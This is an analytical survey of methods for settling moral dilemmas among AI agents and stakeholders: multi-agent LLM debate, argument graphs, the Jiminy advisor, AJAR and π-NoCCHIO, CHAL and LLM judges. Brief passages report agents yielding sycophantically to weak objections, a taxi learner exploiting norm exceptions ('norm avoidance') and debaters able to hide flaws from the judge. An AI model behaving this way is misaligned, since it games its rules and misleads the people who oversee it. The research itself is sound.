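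There is some reason to doubt the first source on moral questions. In the experiment mentioned earlier, models yielded to valid and misleading moral objections alike, which suggests that they may not weigh objections by quality. The second source is more promising for a panel of stakeholders. The teenager may know that the marijuana is for a medical purpose, and an agent that passes this on gives the others a fact as well as another opinion to count.

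### Debate against voting without debate

Choi and colleagues tested the theory with five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. They compared several forms of debate with a majority vote on the copies' first answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent got 72.1% right on average and the majority vote got 76.9%. The best form of debate got 73.8% after two rounds, and the same form got 70.5% after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, the majority vote also beat the best form of debate, by 72.4% to 69.9%.

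The researchers describe the agents' average accuracy over the rounds as "essentially flat". It was flat on some tasks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell steadily from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. Debate made those agents worse, which the neutral model doesn't predict. In a more direct test, the researchers reran the next round five times and averaged the results, which came much closer to the theory.

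Some results favour debate. When the agents had different professional personas, such as doctor and psychologist, one form of debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a majority vote. Debate was also often slightly ahead on the task closest to ethics, choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two texts. But nearly all the scores on that task were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence about moral judgment.

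Choi and colleagues also found a possible reason why earlier studies reported more favorable results for debate. Those studies used a program to extract the final answer from each response, and it sometimes missed correct answers. On one set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and majority voting 67.0% with the older extraction method. With a fixed answer format, debate scored 88.7% and majority voting 94.0%.

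Debate did much better when the researchers made agents keep any correct answer they reached. On formal logic, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%, but it requires knowing the right answer in advance. A practical substitute, in which agents sometimes copy the previous round's majority, helped on average but still didn't beat a majority vote without debate. It would be an odd choice for a moral dilemma, since it favours whichever view the designer assigned to the most agents.

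### A shift towards utilitarian verdicts

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found that when copies of the same model discuss a moral dilemma, their average verdict shifts in a particular direction. This shouldn't happen if the copies are only exchanging answers sampled from the same beliefs. They gave six models classic dilemmas about harming someone for the greater good, and had them rate how acceptable the harmful choice was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the solo condition, a model gave one rating and argued for it. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model took turns for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a consensus. Each copy then gave a final rating in private.

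Groups gave higher ratings than solo models. The increase occurred mostly in personal dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing one person to save five. In these, being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. If a solo model had a 30% chance of rating an action above the neutral point, a group member would have about a 44% chance. Ratings didn't change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that diverts the harm. Pairs and trios didn't differ significantly.

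| Model | Group effect (log-odds) | Multiplier on the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

GPT-4.1's effect was significant only in groups of three. When the models rated personal dilemmas alone, their average ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ. These averages are below the neutral rating of 4, so a higher rating often meant weaker disapproval rather than approval.

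One of the published transcripts shows how such a shift can happen. In the case, which resembles *Sophie's Choice*, an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The first agent rates handing over a child at 2, the second at 3, and the ratings then rise to 4, 5 and 6. One agent privately gives it a 7. Neither agent raises a serious objection. They praise each other's points, repeat the phrase "moral resilience" and suggest that the previous score may have been too low. Handing over one child may well be the right choice, since refusing means that both die, but the agents raise their ratings without answering the case against it.

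The reason groups shift is less clear. Human groups also become more utilitarian, and a study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. They argue that models differ from people, and that some become more impartial between strangers and those close to them while others give less weight to norms. Their evidence for impartiality is confusing, because the text reports an overall increase but the estimates for five of the six models are negative. In every model, the estimates for impartiality and acceptance of direct harm have opposite signs, so it is unlikely that both rose. On another questionnaire, the overall change was significant only where the best outcome broke no norm, which can't explain a greater willingness to break norms. Llama 3.3 groups even became more favourable to some actions with the worst overall outcome. The evidence seems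 to support little more than the "diverse profiles" mentioned in the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

The comparison is also uneven, because the solo models answered once, while the groups had six rounds and were told to seek consensus. A useful control would have a single model reconsider its own answer six times. If its ratings rose just as much, repeated reflection would explain the shift, rather than the presence of other agents.

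### Agreement and distance from human judgments

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues tested groups of different models on 1,000 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Five models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, first voted privately. If they disagreed, they spoke in random order for up to five rounds. They agreed on 36.4% of the dilemmas at the start and 94.7% by the end.

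The researchers calculated how much each attribute, such as age or species, changed the chance of being spared, and compared this with the human figure. The average gap was 0.209 for the models' first votes and 0.315 for the group verdicts. On humans versus animals, the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.37 because the groups settled on simple rules such as always saving the humans. On age and gender, the group verdicts were closer to the human figures than the first votes were. Todorov and colleagues conclude that deliberation worsens moral alignment.

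The rise in agreement is hard to dispute, but the conclusion about alignment is weaker than it looks. The researchers pooled individual votes before the debate but used one verdict per group after it, and turning votes into a group verdict makes preferences more extreme even without discussion. If each of five models independently votes to save the humans 80% of the time, about 80% of their pooled votes will be for saving the humans, but a majority vote will save them 94% of the time.

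Comparing each model's own votes before and after the debate avoids much of this problem. Qwen moved 0.209 further from the human figures and Grok moved 0.038 further. GPT-4.1 mini hardly changed, DeepSeek moved slightly closer, and Llama moved 0.065 closer. On average, the models moved about 0.036 further away, roughly a third of the headline figure of 0.106, and most of that comes from Qwen.

Even a larger gap would not prove that the groups' verdicts were morally worse. The human participants strongly preferred to spare the young, which was one of their strongest preferences. A group that gave age less weight would move away from the participants' judgments while arguably treating people more equally.

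## Deciding from the structure of the arguments

When agents answer one another in conversation, the verdict can depend on who spoke first, as it did with GPT-4.1. A rule based on an argument graph uses only which arguments attack which, so the order in which agents present them doesn't affect the verdict. Repeating an argument doesn't help either, because the copy has the same attackers as the original and gets the same result.

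### Argument graphs and extensions

Dung's 1995 article treats arguments as points with no inner structure, so a point may stand for a page of legal reasoning or a single sensor reading. Dung summed up the approach with an old saying, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* repeats: "The one who has the last word laughs best." An argument survives if every attack on it has an answer.

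An extension is a set of arguments that a reasoner can accept together. Two conditions do most of the work in defining one. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another member. A set defends an argument if, whenever something attacks that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, and an admissible set that leaves out nothing it defends is complete. Dung's main kinds of extension build on these conditions:

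- The **grounded extension** is the smallest complete set. Every graph has exactly one, though it may be empty.
- A **preferred extension** is a complete set that is as large as possible, meaning that no other complete set contains all of it and more. Every graph has at least one and may have several.
- A **stable extension** is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. It leaves nothing undecided, but some graphs don't have one.

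A simple procedure finds the grounded extension:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Whatever remains is undecided.

The thesis gives an example with four arguments. Argument b attacks a, c attacks b, and d attacks both a and c. Nothing attacks d, so the procedure accepts it and rejects a and c. Only c attacks b, so the procedure accepts b as well, and the grounded extension is {b, d}.

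When three arguments form a circle, with X attacking Y, Y attacking Z and Z attacking X, every argument has an attacker, so the procedure never starts and the grounded extension is empty. No stable extension exists, because any two of the arguments conflict, and accepting only one, such as X, leaves out Z, which X doesn't attack. The only preferred extension is the empty set.

The choice between these definitions affects what a machine does. As Liao and colleagues note in the 2023 article, the grounded extension is unique and quick to compute, but it easily yields no recommendation. Stable extensions give solid reasons, but they don't always exist, and the machine then receives nothing. Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions because these accept as much as possible, although there may be several.

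### The smart home's five arguments

In 2019, Liao and colleagues labelled the smart home's five arguments A to E:

- **A** (parents): The home should tell the parents, and therefore should not call the police.
- **B** (law): The smoking is illegal, so the home should call the police.
- **C** (manufacturer): For the customers' good, the home should not call the police unless the law requires it.
- **D** (teenager): The purpose may be medical, and then the smoking does not count as illegal.
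- **E** (observation): The smoking is recreational.

There are six attacks. A and B attack each other because their conclusions contradict each other, and B and C attack each other for the same reason. D attacks B's inference that the teenager's smoking is illegal, without disputing that the teenager is smoking or making any claim about the police. E attacks D by contradicting its assumption that the purpose is medical.

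The grounded procedure accepts E, which has no attackers, and rejects D. It then stops because A and B still attack each other, as do B and C. The grounded extension is {E}, which establishes that the smoking is recreational but gives the home no instruction about the police.

The arguments have two preferred extensions. Accepting {B, E}, where B attacks A and C and E attacks D, means the home calls the police. Accepting {A, C, E}, where A and C both attack B, means it does not. Both sets are also stable, since each attacks every argument it leaves out, so the structure alone does not settle whether the home should call.

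This deadlock depends on observation E. If the sensors cannot detect why the teenager is smoking, E is missing, so the assumption behind D stands and nothing attacks D. The procedure then accepts D, rejects B and accepts A and C. All the definitions give the same result, {A, C, D}, and the home does not involve the police. A single sensor reading therefore turns a clear answer into a dilemma, and a designer who decides what the home should assume without that reading is also making a moral decision.

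The result also depends on how someone divides the material into arguments. A contains two claims, that the home should tell the parents and that it should therefore not call the police. Only the second conflicts with B. If the graph shows them as separate arguments, nothing attacks the first, and the grounded extension includes it. The cautious procedure would then recommend telling the parents and leave open only whether to call the police as well. Liao and colleagues mention that they left some of these smaller arguments out of the graph, which in this case hides the one action that nobody on the panel opposes.

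### Ranking the values behind the arguments

To break the tie, Liao and colleagues compare the value labels of the norms behind each preferred extension's arguments. Observations such as E have no value labels.

| Extension | Verdict | Values |
|---|---|---|
| {B, E} | Call the police | Legality, health |
| {A, C, E} | Do not call | Responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers, health |

They assume this ranking, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers, health. The ranking only orders single values, so the system also needs a rule for comparing sets of values. They consider two such rules, with names taken from earlier work on argumentation.

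Under the "democratic" rule, set X is at least as good as set Y if, for every value in Y, X contains one that ranks at least as high. {B, E} contains legality, which outranks every value in {A, C, E}, so {B, E} is at least as good as {A, C, E} but not vice versa. {B, E} therefore wins, and the home calls the police.

Under the "elitist" rule, X is at least as good as Y if no value in X ranks below the lowest-ranked value in Y. Health comes last in the ranking and is in both sets, so each set is at least as good as the other and the result is a tie.

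When the values form a single ranking, as they do here, the democratic rule in effect compares the highest value in each set, and the elitist rule compares the lowest. The names are misleading, because neither rule counts how many values a set serves or how many stakeholders support it. Under the democratic rule, a side wins if only its set contains the top value, so ranking legality first nearly decides the case in advance.

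Stranger still, under the elitist rule a stakeholder can improve its position by declaring fewer values, without changing its reasons. The parents' first norm, that smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, carries the label "health". If they had left that label off, the lowest value in {A, C, E} would be "good to customers", which ranks above health, and {A, C, E} would win outright. If the law had instead left "health" off its own norm, the police would win.

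Someone has to supply the ranking. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to do so when they approve a system for sale, and suggest that users could set their own for non-critical systems. A family that put autonomy first would reverse the democratic verdict, because autonomy appears only in {A, C, E}. Liao and colleagues list the choice of ranking as an open problem and suggest that stakeholders might argue about it too. That would produce a second graph, which could end in a tie as the first did.

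### Attacks that fail

Another method applies the ranking earlier. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon gives each argument one value. An attack fails if the attacked argument's value ranks higher than the attacker's. The program deletes the failed attacks and evaluates what is left as an ordinary graph. Arguments about facts get the highest rank, so an appeal to a value can't defeat them.

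To apply this method to the smart home, suppose A serves autonomy, B serves legality and C serves privacy. If legality ranks highest, the attacks by A and C on B fail, but B's attacks on them succeed. The remaining attacks are E on D, D on B, and B on A and C. The procedure therefore accepts E, rejects D, accepts B, and rejects A and C. The grounded extension, which previously left A, B and C undecided, is now {B, E}.

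If autonomy comes first, legality second and privacy last, A defeats B, and B does not defeat A. C's attack on B fails, but the procedure still accepts C because A defeats B, C's only attacker. The result is {A, C, E}. Of the six possible rankings of the three values, only the two that put legality first lead the home to call the police.

Bench-Capon calls a ranking of values an audience, and distinguishes arguments that every audience accepts from those that only some accept. In the smart home example, every audience accepts E, none accepts D, and the acceptance of A, B and C depends on the audience. This distinction is useful even when nobody can agree on a ranking, because it separates disputes about facts from disputes about values. If E were missing, D would defeat B for every audience, so the disagreement between the family and the law over legality and autonomy would not need to be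 settled. Where audiences differ, someone still has to combine their evaluations of the graph, which is a voting problem.

### The three stages of the Jiminy advisor

Liao and colleagues' 2023 version of Jiminy drops the fixed ranking of values because stakeholders may never agree on one. It first checks whether the stakeholders' separate recommendations conflict. If they do, it tries three ways to resolve the conflict, the last of which uses the stakeholders' relative authority.

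In the worked example, a smart speaker records its users and picks up information about a serious danger to society. The user's norms are that the device should protect privacy and report such dangers. The legal norms are that the device must obey the law and that any company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The manufacturer's norms are that the device should collect data without permission when it detects a danger, and that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there.

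| Stage | What changes | What the speaker could be told to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | Each stakeholder reasons alone | Law: comply with the law. User: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission |
| 1. Combine the arguments | Stakeholders' arguments can attack one another | Either collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| 2. Combine the norms | New arguments can use norms from several stakeholders | Comply with the law, report and follow the GDPR; or collect data and report; or follow the GDPR and protect privacy |
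| 3. Apply priority rules | Some attacks disappear or reverse | Comply with the law, report and follow the GDPR |

In the first stage, the demand to comply with the law drops out. The manufacturer's argument for collecting data attacks it, and it cannot attack back because the designers listed the conflict in one direction only. The merits of obeying the law do not affect this result. The user's wish to report dangers comes back, because the manufacturer's argument now attacks the user's own concern for privacy, which had suppressed that wish.

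The second stage produces an argument that no stakeholder could have made alone. The manufacturer supplies the premise that it does business in Norway, and the law supplies the rule that such companies must follow the GDPR. This argument attacks the case for collecting data without permission, which reinstates the law's general demand. It also leaves the speaker with three options instead of two, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the stage made matters worse in this case. In a variant where the law permits the company not to protect users' privacy, the same stage resolves the dilemma, and the speaker complies with the law and reports the danger.

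The third stage uses Jiminy's own rules. If the device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. If there is a critical danger, the law also outranks the user; otherwise the user outranks the law. Jiminy works out which priorities apply before it weighs the stakeholders' obligations, so no stakeholder can gain priority just by insisting on its own description of the case.

In the smart home, the first stage gives the two preferred extensions above. The second stage might weaken the manufacturer's position. The manufacturer's norm allows reporting when the law requires it, and the law's norms do require it, so combining the two creates an exception to C. But the parents' argument has no such exception, so A and B still conflict, and the result depends on the priority rules. One rule that Liao and colleagues suggest gives the law precedence in life-threatening situations, which hardly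 covers a teenager smoking marijuana. The home would need another rule, and whoever wrote it would be deciding which argument wins.

Liao and colleagues assume that these priority rules are given, and say that their source depends on the field of use. If several options survive even the third stage, Jiminy can let the machine choose, or give it the obligations from as many extensions as can be combined without a dilemma. A self-driving car may run out of time before then, since each stage can multiply the number of candidate extensions. It could then use the best recommendation available. For sensitive uses, Liao and colleagues suggest stopping at the first stage that resolves the dilemma, to avoid ranking the stakeholders unless there is no other way.

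Designers have to foresee the morally sensitive situations even if they use Jiminy, so they could instead settle each one before the product is sold. In a short summary of the article, Liao and colleagues reply that stakeholders change during a machine's lifetime. With Jiminy, an engineer can add or remove a stakeholder and still trace which stakeholder supported which decision. This is a good reason to keep the norms separate, at least where the stakeholders do change, but it doesn't show that the decisions are good. Liao and colleagues concede that the shortcomings of any method of this kind are still difficult to evaluate.

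### Turning accepted arguments into rewards

Jiminy advises a machine before it acts, whereas AJAR ("A Judging Agents-based RL-framework") uses arguments to train one. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis by Benoît Alcaraz, describes AJAR, which he helped to develop, and builds a successor. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time.

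In AJAR, each moral value has its own judging agent with its own argument graph. Some arguments count for the learner's last action and some against it, and others only attack other arguments. After each action, the judge keeps the arguments that apply to the new situation and computes an extension, such as the grounded one. One way to score the action is then

score = accepted arguments for ÷ (accepted arguments for + accepted arguments against),

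with a score of ½ if there are none on either side. A function combines the scores from all the judges with the reward for the learner's ordinary task.

Suppose a judge assesses environmental sustainability. If a device produces high emissions, the judge accepts one argument against the action and none in favour, so the score is 0. If the device also runs only rarely, a neutral argument defeats the one about emissions. No accepted argument is then for or against the action, and the score rises to ½. If the device has low emissions, the score is 1.

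Unlike an extension, this score depends on how many arguments each side has. One argument for an action and one against it give a score of ½. If a designer splits the favourable argument in two, the score rises to ⅔, although the reasons are the same. Alcaraz criticises the method of combining the scores as largely arbitrary and objects that each value has a single judge, which receives no input from the others. Because moral scores and task rewards are added together, the learner can offset a wrong with a high enough task reward.

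In its successor, π-NoCCHIO (2026), avatars for several stakeholders instead argue over whether a norm applies to the learner's current situation. In one example, a norm forbids taxis from stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are an exception, and the law's avatar replies that there is free parking nearby. The grounded extension then contains the norm, so a taxi that has stopped on the road receives a violation signal of −1. If two stakeholders' arguments attack each other and leave the norm undecided, a ranking of the stakeholders breaks the tie.

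The learner keeps separate estimates of the reward and the violations it should expect from each action. It picks the actions with the fewest expected violations, and chooses among those by reward. In one of Alcaraz's illustrations, the taxi wants to pick up a nearby customer:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking area at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
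| Drive to the parking area at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the parking area at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. A system that added rewards and penalties would stop on the road unless the penalty for a violation were large enough. Designers who find the taxi's procedure too strict can allow a margin. With a margin of 0.3, the taxi would also consider an action with 0.2 expected violations and take it if it brought a higher reward.

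Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a 10-by-10 grid. The norms forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, with exceptions that the avatars debated. During 2 million training steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop processor, the taxi quickly learned to avoid violations and earned close to the highest reward possible without them. So the learner can follow norms that depend on context, at least in a small world where the designer wrote the norms, the exceptions and the facts that trigger them. A test like this cannot show whether the exceptions were good ones.

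Jiminy makes every stakeholder's norms public, and Alcaraz worries that companies would respond by withholding arguments. π-NoCCHIO has a practical advantage here because a trained agent no longer needs its avatars. An engineer can remove them before the product is sold and reconnect them if investigators need to explain an accident. However, the avatars judge an action only after it has happened. This is harmless in a simulation, but a smart home could not be trained by letting it call the police on real teenagers.

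A learning agent can also exploit exceptions, a problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. In his taxi example, the speed limit outside cities doesn't apply when the customer is late. A taxi might learn to drive slowly until its customer is late and then speed. It would never violate a norm that was in force, and every step would be acceptable under the argument graph.

### Arguments about uncertain outcomes

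None of these graphs includes probabilities, although the consequences of a home calling the police are uncertain. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) deals with sequences of actions that have uncertain outcomes and that several moral theories judge differently. It uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The planner evaluates a decision from the standpoint of each possible outcome, checking whether it was defensible given what the decision-maker knew at the time.

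This lets arguments from different theories attack one another without converting duties and welfare into the same units. In the smart home, one branch might end with a warning from an officer and another with a criminal record. A consequentialist could use the second branch to attack the decision to call because of the harm to the teenager. A deontologist could use a branch where the home kept quiet to attack the silence as a breach of a legal duty. The paper's case study, whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it, is an old one in this field. A single case can show that the method runs but gives little idea of how often its verdicts would be right.

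### What consistency requires

Formal argumentation has standard requirements for what a system may conclude. Liao and colleagues take theirs from work by Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud in 2007:

- **Direct consistency:** no extension contains contradictory conclusions.
- **Closure under subarguments:** whoever accepts an argument accepts the smaller arguments inside it. A home that accepts A must accept that it should tell the parents.
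- **Closure under strict rules:** a strict rule has no exceptions, so if its premises are among the conclusions, its conclusion must be there too.
- **Indirect consistency:** the conclusions remain free of contradiction after all the strict rules have been applied.

The last two catch contradictions that are not explicit. Suppose a system concludes that the home should call the police and that it should keep the matter within the family. Neither conclusion is the negation of the other, but under a strict rule, whoever calls the police has not kept the matter within the family, so the two conclusions contradict each other.

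Liao and colleagues prove that Jiminy's extensions meet the first two requirements for facts, classifications and obligations. The last two hold trivially, since Jiminy has no strict rules and treats every norm as open to exceptions. This makes the proof easier, but a designer has to list incompatible conclusions by hand. If a pair is missing from the list, the system can recommend both. The speaker's final instructions include both reporting what it recorded to the authorities and complying with the GDPR because nobody listed these as a conflict. A lawyer would have to judge whether they are compatible.

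Even a perfect list of requirements would guarantee only that each extension is consistent, given the arguments and any ranking of values or stakeholders. In the smart home example, both preferred extensions are consistent, but they recommend opposite actions. Ranking autonomy above legality is as consistent as the reverse. If a legislature legalised marijuana while the law's avatar kept the old norm, the home could keep calling the police without any inconsistency. The requirements therefore secure part of consistency, as defined earlier, but have no bearing on accuracy.

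These guarantees are still worth having because a system that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, and a judge or a panel of language models doesn't offer them. A graph also makes mistakes easier to find. A parent who objects to the police verdict can see that it depends on the ranking of legality, or on a single sensor reading, and can dispute that.

### Building graphs from ordinary text

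These methods assume that somebody has already drawn the graph. In 2019, Liao and colleagues described the automatic extraction of arguments from text as a very new field, and as a different task from constructing new arguments during a debate. Language models have since made part of the work easier. In *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2024) gave models pairs of texts and asked whether one supported or attacked the other. With suitable prompts, general-purpose models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral clearly outperformed the best earlier system, which used a smaller model trained for the task.

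This result is encouraging, and current models are much stronger. But the models in that experiment received the arguments already separated and paired. To build the smart home's graph from a conversation, a model would also have to identify the unstated assumption about medical use that D depends on, and determine whether A is one argument or two. It would then have to get every arrow right. If it classified each of the six attacks correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all six right only about 53% of the time.

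Some of those errors would change the verdict. If the model misses E's attack on D, the procedure accepts D and rejects B, and the verdict is that the home should not call the police. If it misses B's attack on A or on C, that argument is left unattacked and defeats B, with the same result. Missing any one of the other three arrows does not change the verdict. So half of the possible single omissions give a firm answer to a question that should stay open, and that answer is always not to call the police. The average accuracy over all pairs would not show this, because it counts every arrow equally.

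Alcaraz suggests a more cautious approach, in which a language model would turn images, sounds or text into simple facts, such as whether a car is parked, and leave the arguments to the avatars. He expects this to cost more and be harder to set up than ordinary code. He also developed an algorithm, ARIA, that learns the exceptions to a norm from records of behaviour once someone supplies the norm, so a designer doesn't have to think of every exception. But the records show what people do, which may not be what they should do. If drivers in the data usually speed when they are late, ARIA may treat lateness as an argument against the speed limit.

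## Deciding by a judge

Unlike an argument graph, a judge can tell a strong argument from a weak one. A judge can also handle whatever the agents write, because nobody has to map out beforehand which arguments attack which. But the result depends on the judge's standards and habits, which are harder to inspect than the arrows in a graph.

### What a judge reads and returns

The judge normally receives the question, the options and a transcript of the arguments, but not everything the agents wrote. In a debate prompt from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each debater writes private reasoning in one field and an argument in another, and the judge sees only the argument. A debater could therefore notice a flaw in its own case and leave it out of the argument. Some designers also anonymise the arguments so that their source can't influence the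 decision, as Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) do in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*.

In the simplest version, the judge names the better side. The judge can also score each side on several criteria, such as relevance, accuracy and reasoning in D3, and a program then compares the totals. Scores show how close the decision was and let a designer reweight the criteria and recalculate the verdict without running the judge again.

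### How CHAL turns scores into a verdict

CHAL, the system in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, has its judge rule on single exchanges instead of the debate as a whole. Each agent has a written belief, which consists of a thesis, the claims that support it, and the definitions, assumptions and evidence behind those claims. In each round, every agent challenges parts of every other agent's belief, and the target refutes the challenge, concedes or defers. With three agents, each making two challenges to each of the others, a round has 12 exchanges. The judge reads each challenge together with its rebuttal but doesn't see the agents' personas.

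For each exchange, the judge gives both sides a logic score and an ethics score from 0 to 1. The logic score reflects whether the premises support the conclusion. The ethics score reflects how well the argument does by a moral theory that the user has chosen, such as utilitarianism, deontology or care ethics. The prompt explains what the numbers mean. On the ethics scale, for example, 0.1 to 0.3 means significant ethical concerns. The user also sets two weights that add up to 1, and each side's total is

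total = logic weight × logic score + ethics weight × ethics score.

The challenge succeeds if the challenger's total is higher than the defender's by at least a set threshold, and the rebuttal succeeds if the defender's total is higher by at least that much. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved.

Suppose the law's agent challenges the family's view that only the parents should hear about the marijuana. It argues that possession is illegal and that illegal behaviour is a matter for the police. The family's agent replies that a police record would harm the teenager far more than the offence justifies. The judge gives the law's agent 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, and the family's agent 0.5 for logic and 0.8 for ethics. These scores are invented, and the threshold is 0.05.

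| What the judge counts | Law's agent (challenger) | Family's agent (defender) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 0.80 | 0.50 | The challenge succeeds |
| Logic and ethics equally | 0.55 | 0.65 | The rebuttal succeeds |
| Ethics only | 0.30 | 0.80 | The rebuttal succeeds |

The arguments and scores are the same in every row. The challenge succeeds if the weight on logic is about 0.69 or more, and the rebuttal succeeds if that weight is about 0.56 or less. Between those values, the exchange is unresolved. A higher threshold widens this range. With a threshold of 0.2, the judge would also leave the exchange unresolved when the weights are equal.

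Adding the scores also lets a high ethics score make up for a low logic score. With equal weights, the family's agent wins even though its reasoning has significant gaps on CHAL's scale. A designer who objects to that could require a minimum logic score before the ethics score counts.

### What an agent loses with an exchange

In an ordinary debate, agents decide for themselves whether to give way, and as described earlier, they often give way for bad reasons. In CHAL, the judge's verdict determines whether an agent must revise its belief. An agent that fails to rebut a challenge must weaken at least one part of its belief and record the objection as unanswered or only partly answered. An unresolved exchange adds an open question to the belief, and a successful rebuttal can strengthen the defended part.

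Each definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim has a strength from 0 to 1, and none can be stronger than the weakest part it depends on. A successful attack on a definition can therefore weaken every claim that relies on it. A program then calculates the strength of the thesis from its n claims:

thesis strength = average claim strength × n/(n + 1).

If the family's agent has three claims with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its thesis has a strength of 0.7 × 3/4, or 0.525. If a lost exchange lowers the last claim to 0.3, the thesis falls to 0.45. The second factor is higher for positions that rest on more claims, so an agent could strengthen its thesis by splitting a claim, much as a designer could raise AJAR's score by splitting an argument. One claim with a strength of 0.8 gives a thesis strength of 0.4, but splitting it into two claims of 0.8 each gives 0.53.

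Forced revision can also move an agent away from the view it is supposed to represent. In some of CHAL's test debates, an agent with a supernatural worldview kept losing exchanges about the soul and ended up arguing from neuroscience. That may be progress in a philosophical inquiry, but it would be a fault on a panel of stakeholders, because a family whose agent gradually adopted the legal view would have no one left to speak for it.

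### Changing the judge's values

Tommaso Giovannelli and Griffin Kent, who developed CHAL, tested how much the judge's settings matter. An agent with an empiricist persona debated one with a supernaturalist persona about whether free will exists. Each agent's starting beliefs stayed the same across debates, and only the judge's weights changed. The ethics scores were based on deontology. They ran ten five-round debates for each setting, with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. The winner was the agent with the better average result over all its exchanges.

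| What the judge counted | Empiricist's wins | Supernaturalist's wins | Unresolved exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 7.8% |
| Logic and ethics equally | 10 | 0 | 11.8% |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 | 73.2% |

The wins in the last row add up to 11, presumably because one debate was a tie.

Changing the judge made the other agent win, but this result depends on few exchanges. When only ethics counted, the judge left almost three quarters of the exchanges unresolved, because most challenges raised no ethical issue. The two agents' final theses also had the same average strength, 0.52, so the winner depended on how Giovannelli and Kent scored the exchanges.

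The middle row shows that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. The supernaturalist did worse there than when only logic counted. Most exchanges got neutral ethics scores, so logic decided them, whatever the weights.

A judge that counts only logic isn't neutral either. CHAL's default logic includes Bayesian reasoning, which starts from how probable a claim was before the evidence came in. In one exchange, the judge gave the empiricist 0.8 and the supernaturalist 0.3 on the grounds that a non-physical mind was improbable to begin with and no experiment supported it. A supernaturalist would reject that starting point. But the judge also ruled against the empiricist, who had defined a statement about the physical world as meaningful only if it can be tested. The supernaturalist objected that nobody can test this definition, and the judge upheld the objection by 0.9 to 0.3.

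Whether free will exists is not a moral dilemma, because answering it doesn't require choosing between two duties. Giovannelli and Kent also ran debates on AI rights and genetic modification, but only one on each topic. The smart home example shows that the weights can reverse a verdict on a dilemma, but not how often they would.

### Order flips and abstention

A judge's biases are harder for a user to control than its weights. One common bias is to favour an argument because of where it appears. An experimenter can test for this by showing the judge the same two arguments in both orders. If the judge picks whichever argument comes first each time, its verdict depends on position.

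In the Google DeepMind study *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) ran this test on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that crowd workers had already rated for quality. The judges were a small model, Gemma-4 4B, and a larger one, Gemma-4 31B. A pair counted as resolved if the judge preferred the same argument in both orders.

| | Small judge | Large judge |
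|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people where human preference was strong (resolved pairs) | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Agreement with people where human preference was weak (resolved pairs) | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Pairs left unresolved | 33.5% | 10.7% |

The larger model was much steadier but agreed with people only slightly more often. Agreement of 55% is little better than a coin toss, but it does not necessarily mean the judge is poor if the human raters barely preferred either argument. Arguments about a real dilemma may often be that evenly matched. Because the raters assessed the quality of the arguments, even perfect agreement with them would not show that the judge picks the morally correct option.

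Judging the arguments in both orders and discarding verdicts that flip removes the verdicts that depend on position, but not a preference that stays the same in both orders. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their small judge favoured longer answers, and such a judge can pick the longer argument both times and appear consistent. They addressed this separately with a length penalty.

A judge that abstains from unresolved pairs should give more reliable verdicts, but it gives fewer of them and abstains most often where people need help. The small judge flipped on 35.1% of the pairs that people found closest and on 22.7% of the clearest ones.

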